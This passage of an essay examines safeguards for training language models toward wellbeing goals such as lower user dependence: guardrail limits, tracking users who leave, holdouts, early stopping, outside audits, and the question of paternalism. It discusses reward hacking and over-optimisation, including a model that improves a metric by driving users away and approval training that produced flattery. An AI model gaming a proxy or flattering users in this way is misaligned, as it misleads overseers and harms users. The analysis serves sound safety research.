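Needless referrals lower the dependence rate but worsen other measures. A developer could require a new model to reduce dependence without raising the rate of needless referrals by more than 1 percentage point or the share of users who leave by more than half a point, and without any increase in the share who report feeling worse in a later survey. A colder model that caused 44,000 of a million users to leave would fail this test.

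Each additional limit also makes it more likely that a good model fails by chance. With ten independent limits and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a harmless model has about a 40% chance of breaching at least one. A limit can protect the wrong thing, as it did when Facebook effectively had a limit on lost engagement.

The closest tests on language models combine several preference models into one reward, so that a reply has to satisfy all or most of them. *RubricArmor* lists such ensembles among the common remedies for over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues which found, according to its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If every preference model gives high scores to flattery, the ensemble will too.

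### Counting the people who leave

Following a fixed group of users, including those who quit, addresses the problem in the colder-model example. The developer would only need to give a questionnaire to a random sample of the 44,000 leavers. In a sample of 2,000, about 9.1% would be dependent, give or take 1.3 points. Combining that result with the data on the people who stayed would bring the estimate for the original million back to 1.0%, with a margin of about 0.06 points.

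This calculation assumes that everyone replies. People who have deleted their accounts have little reason to reply, and the developer needs their permission and a way to contact them. The developer must also give the same questionnaire to people who stayed, because the grader has no chats from people who left. Trials of GPT‑4o and Llama have kept 90% to 95% of their paid participants for several weeks, while Anthropic's wellbeing panel kept 28% over six months.

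A random holdout tests whether the new model caused the fall. The comparison still needs to include users who leave, counted in the group they started in. Otherwise the new, colder model would look better because it drove people away. A holdout does not help with hidden cues, because only the new model has learned to avoid them.

The main drawbacks of testing on random groups are that it takes time and that some users go without the improvement. When Facebook tested a ranking with fewer quality terms, the damage to users' activity took far longer than a month to appear. Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes to a feed seldom affect wellbeing or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure. Meta has tested language models on random groups, in the seven-day trials of its AI characters, but it measured engagement.

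### Stopping early

Researchers have tested limited optimisation on language models more thoroughly than most of these safeguards. A developer tries to stop before the gold score starts to fall, either by ending training early or by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score for the same amount of change, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

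Stopping early mainly guards against the extremal mechanism, and it gives up any improvement from further training. It is also hard to know when to stop. In the medical test in *Rubric Dropout*, the best point to stop was around step 240, but the proxy score did not show this. Only an independent measure could show it, and for emotional dependence that measure may take months.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this result carried over to comparisons between whole models, a developer with 12 such comparisons could safely optimise only about a fifth as far as one with a million comparisons between replies (log 12 ≈ 2.5, log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8). That is a big assumption, but the conclusion fits the common-sense view that a few noisy population results can justify only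 modest changes.

### Outside audit

An outside auditor can check whether a company has manipulated its own measure, for example by raising the threshold or dropping a survey with bad results. Facebook's users rated their feeds worse in 2018, and the public learned this three years later from leaked documents. NewsWhip, an outside company, could count divisive articles in the meantime but had no access to the surveys.

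Audits take time, and they raise the same privacy problems as any other access to conversations. Their value depends on what the auditor may see and publish. After METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the public report. CITP avoided this problem by auditing ChatGPT through volunteers' own accounts. Both audits show that outsiders can examine language models in use, but neither audit covered a wellbeing measure that a company had made a target. An auditor of such a measure would need the grader's wording and error rates before and after the training, and the counts of people who left.

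### Who decides which outcome is good?

All these safeguards assume that fewer dependent users is the right goal. A developer has some reasons to pursue such goals even when users haven't asked for them. Training always favours some outcomes over others, and a company that trains only on approval may get flattery, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o. Many population effects are beyond any one user's control. A school-leaver who wants a good opening line can't decide how varied three hundred openings will be, and the sister in the quarrel over a loan has no say in what the assistant tells her brother.

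YouTube openly overrules its users in some cases. It accepts that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but chooses not to recommend them.

The charge of paternalism is much stronger when the outcome is how someone lives. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every evening, knows what it is, and says these are the best hours of his day. A grader may count him among the cases of attachment that the developer wants to reduce. He could reasonably answer that the company knows nothing about his alternatives, and that nobody would make a radio duller because he had grown fond of it. A developer that can lower attachment across millions of people could use the same methods to raise it or to shift their politics, and users could not easily tell.

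People also disagree about what words like "healthy" mean. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's use of "healthy" was "a cover word" for showing less conservative content. Whether or not he was right, a private company had chosen the goal and the weights without asking the people affected.

One answer is to let users choose. Cunningham and colleagues found that platform controls are often little used, so most people get the default the company chose. Individual choices can also add up to a result that few people would choose. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the posts showed less anger and hostility but may have agreed more with users' existing views.

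A developer has the strongest case for steering users when its assistant has told them something false or when they say they want to use it less. It could count as dependent only people who are distressed by their use or have tried to cut down, which would exclude the widower. It has a much weaker case for deciding how much companionship is too much for someone who is content, and a weaker one still for deciding what mix of political opinions a country should have. Before training toward a contested goal, it could publish the target and the measures that can block a release, explain its reasons, and let people outside the company vote on both.
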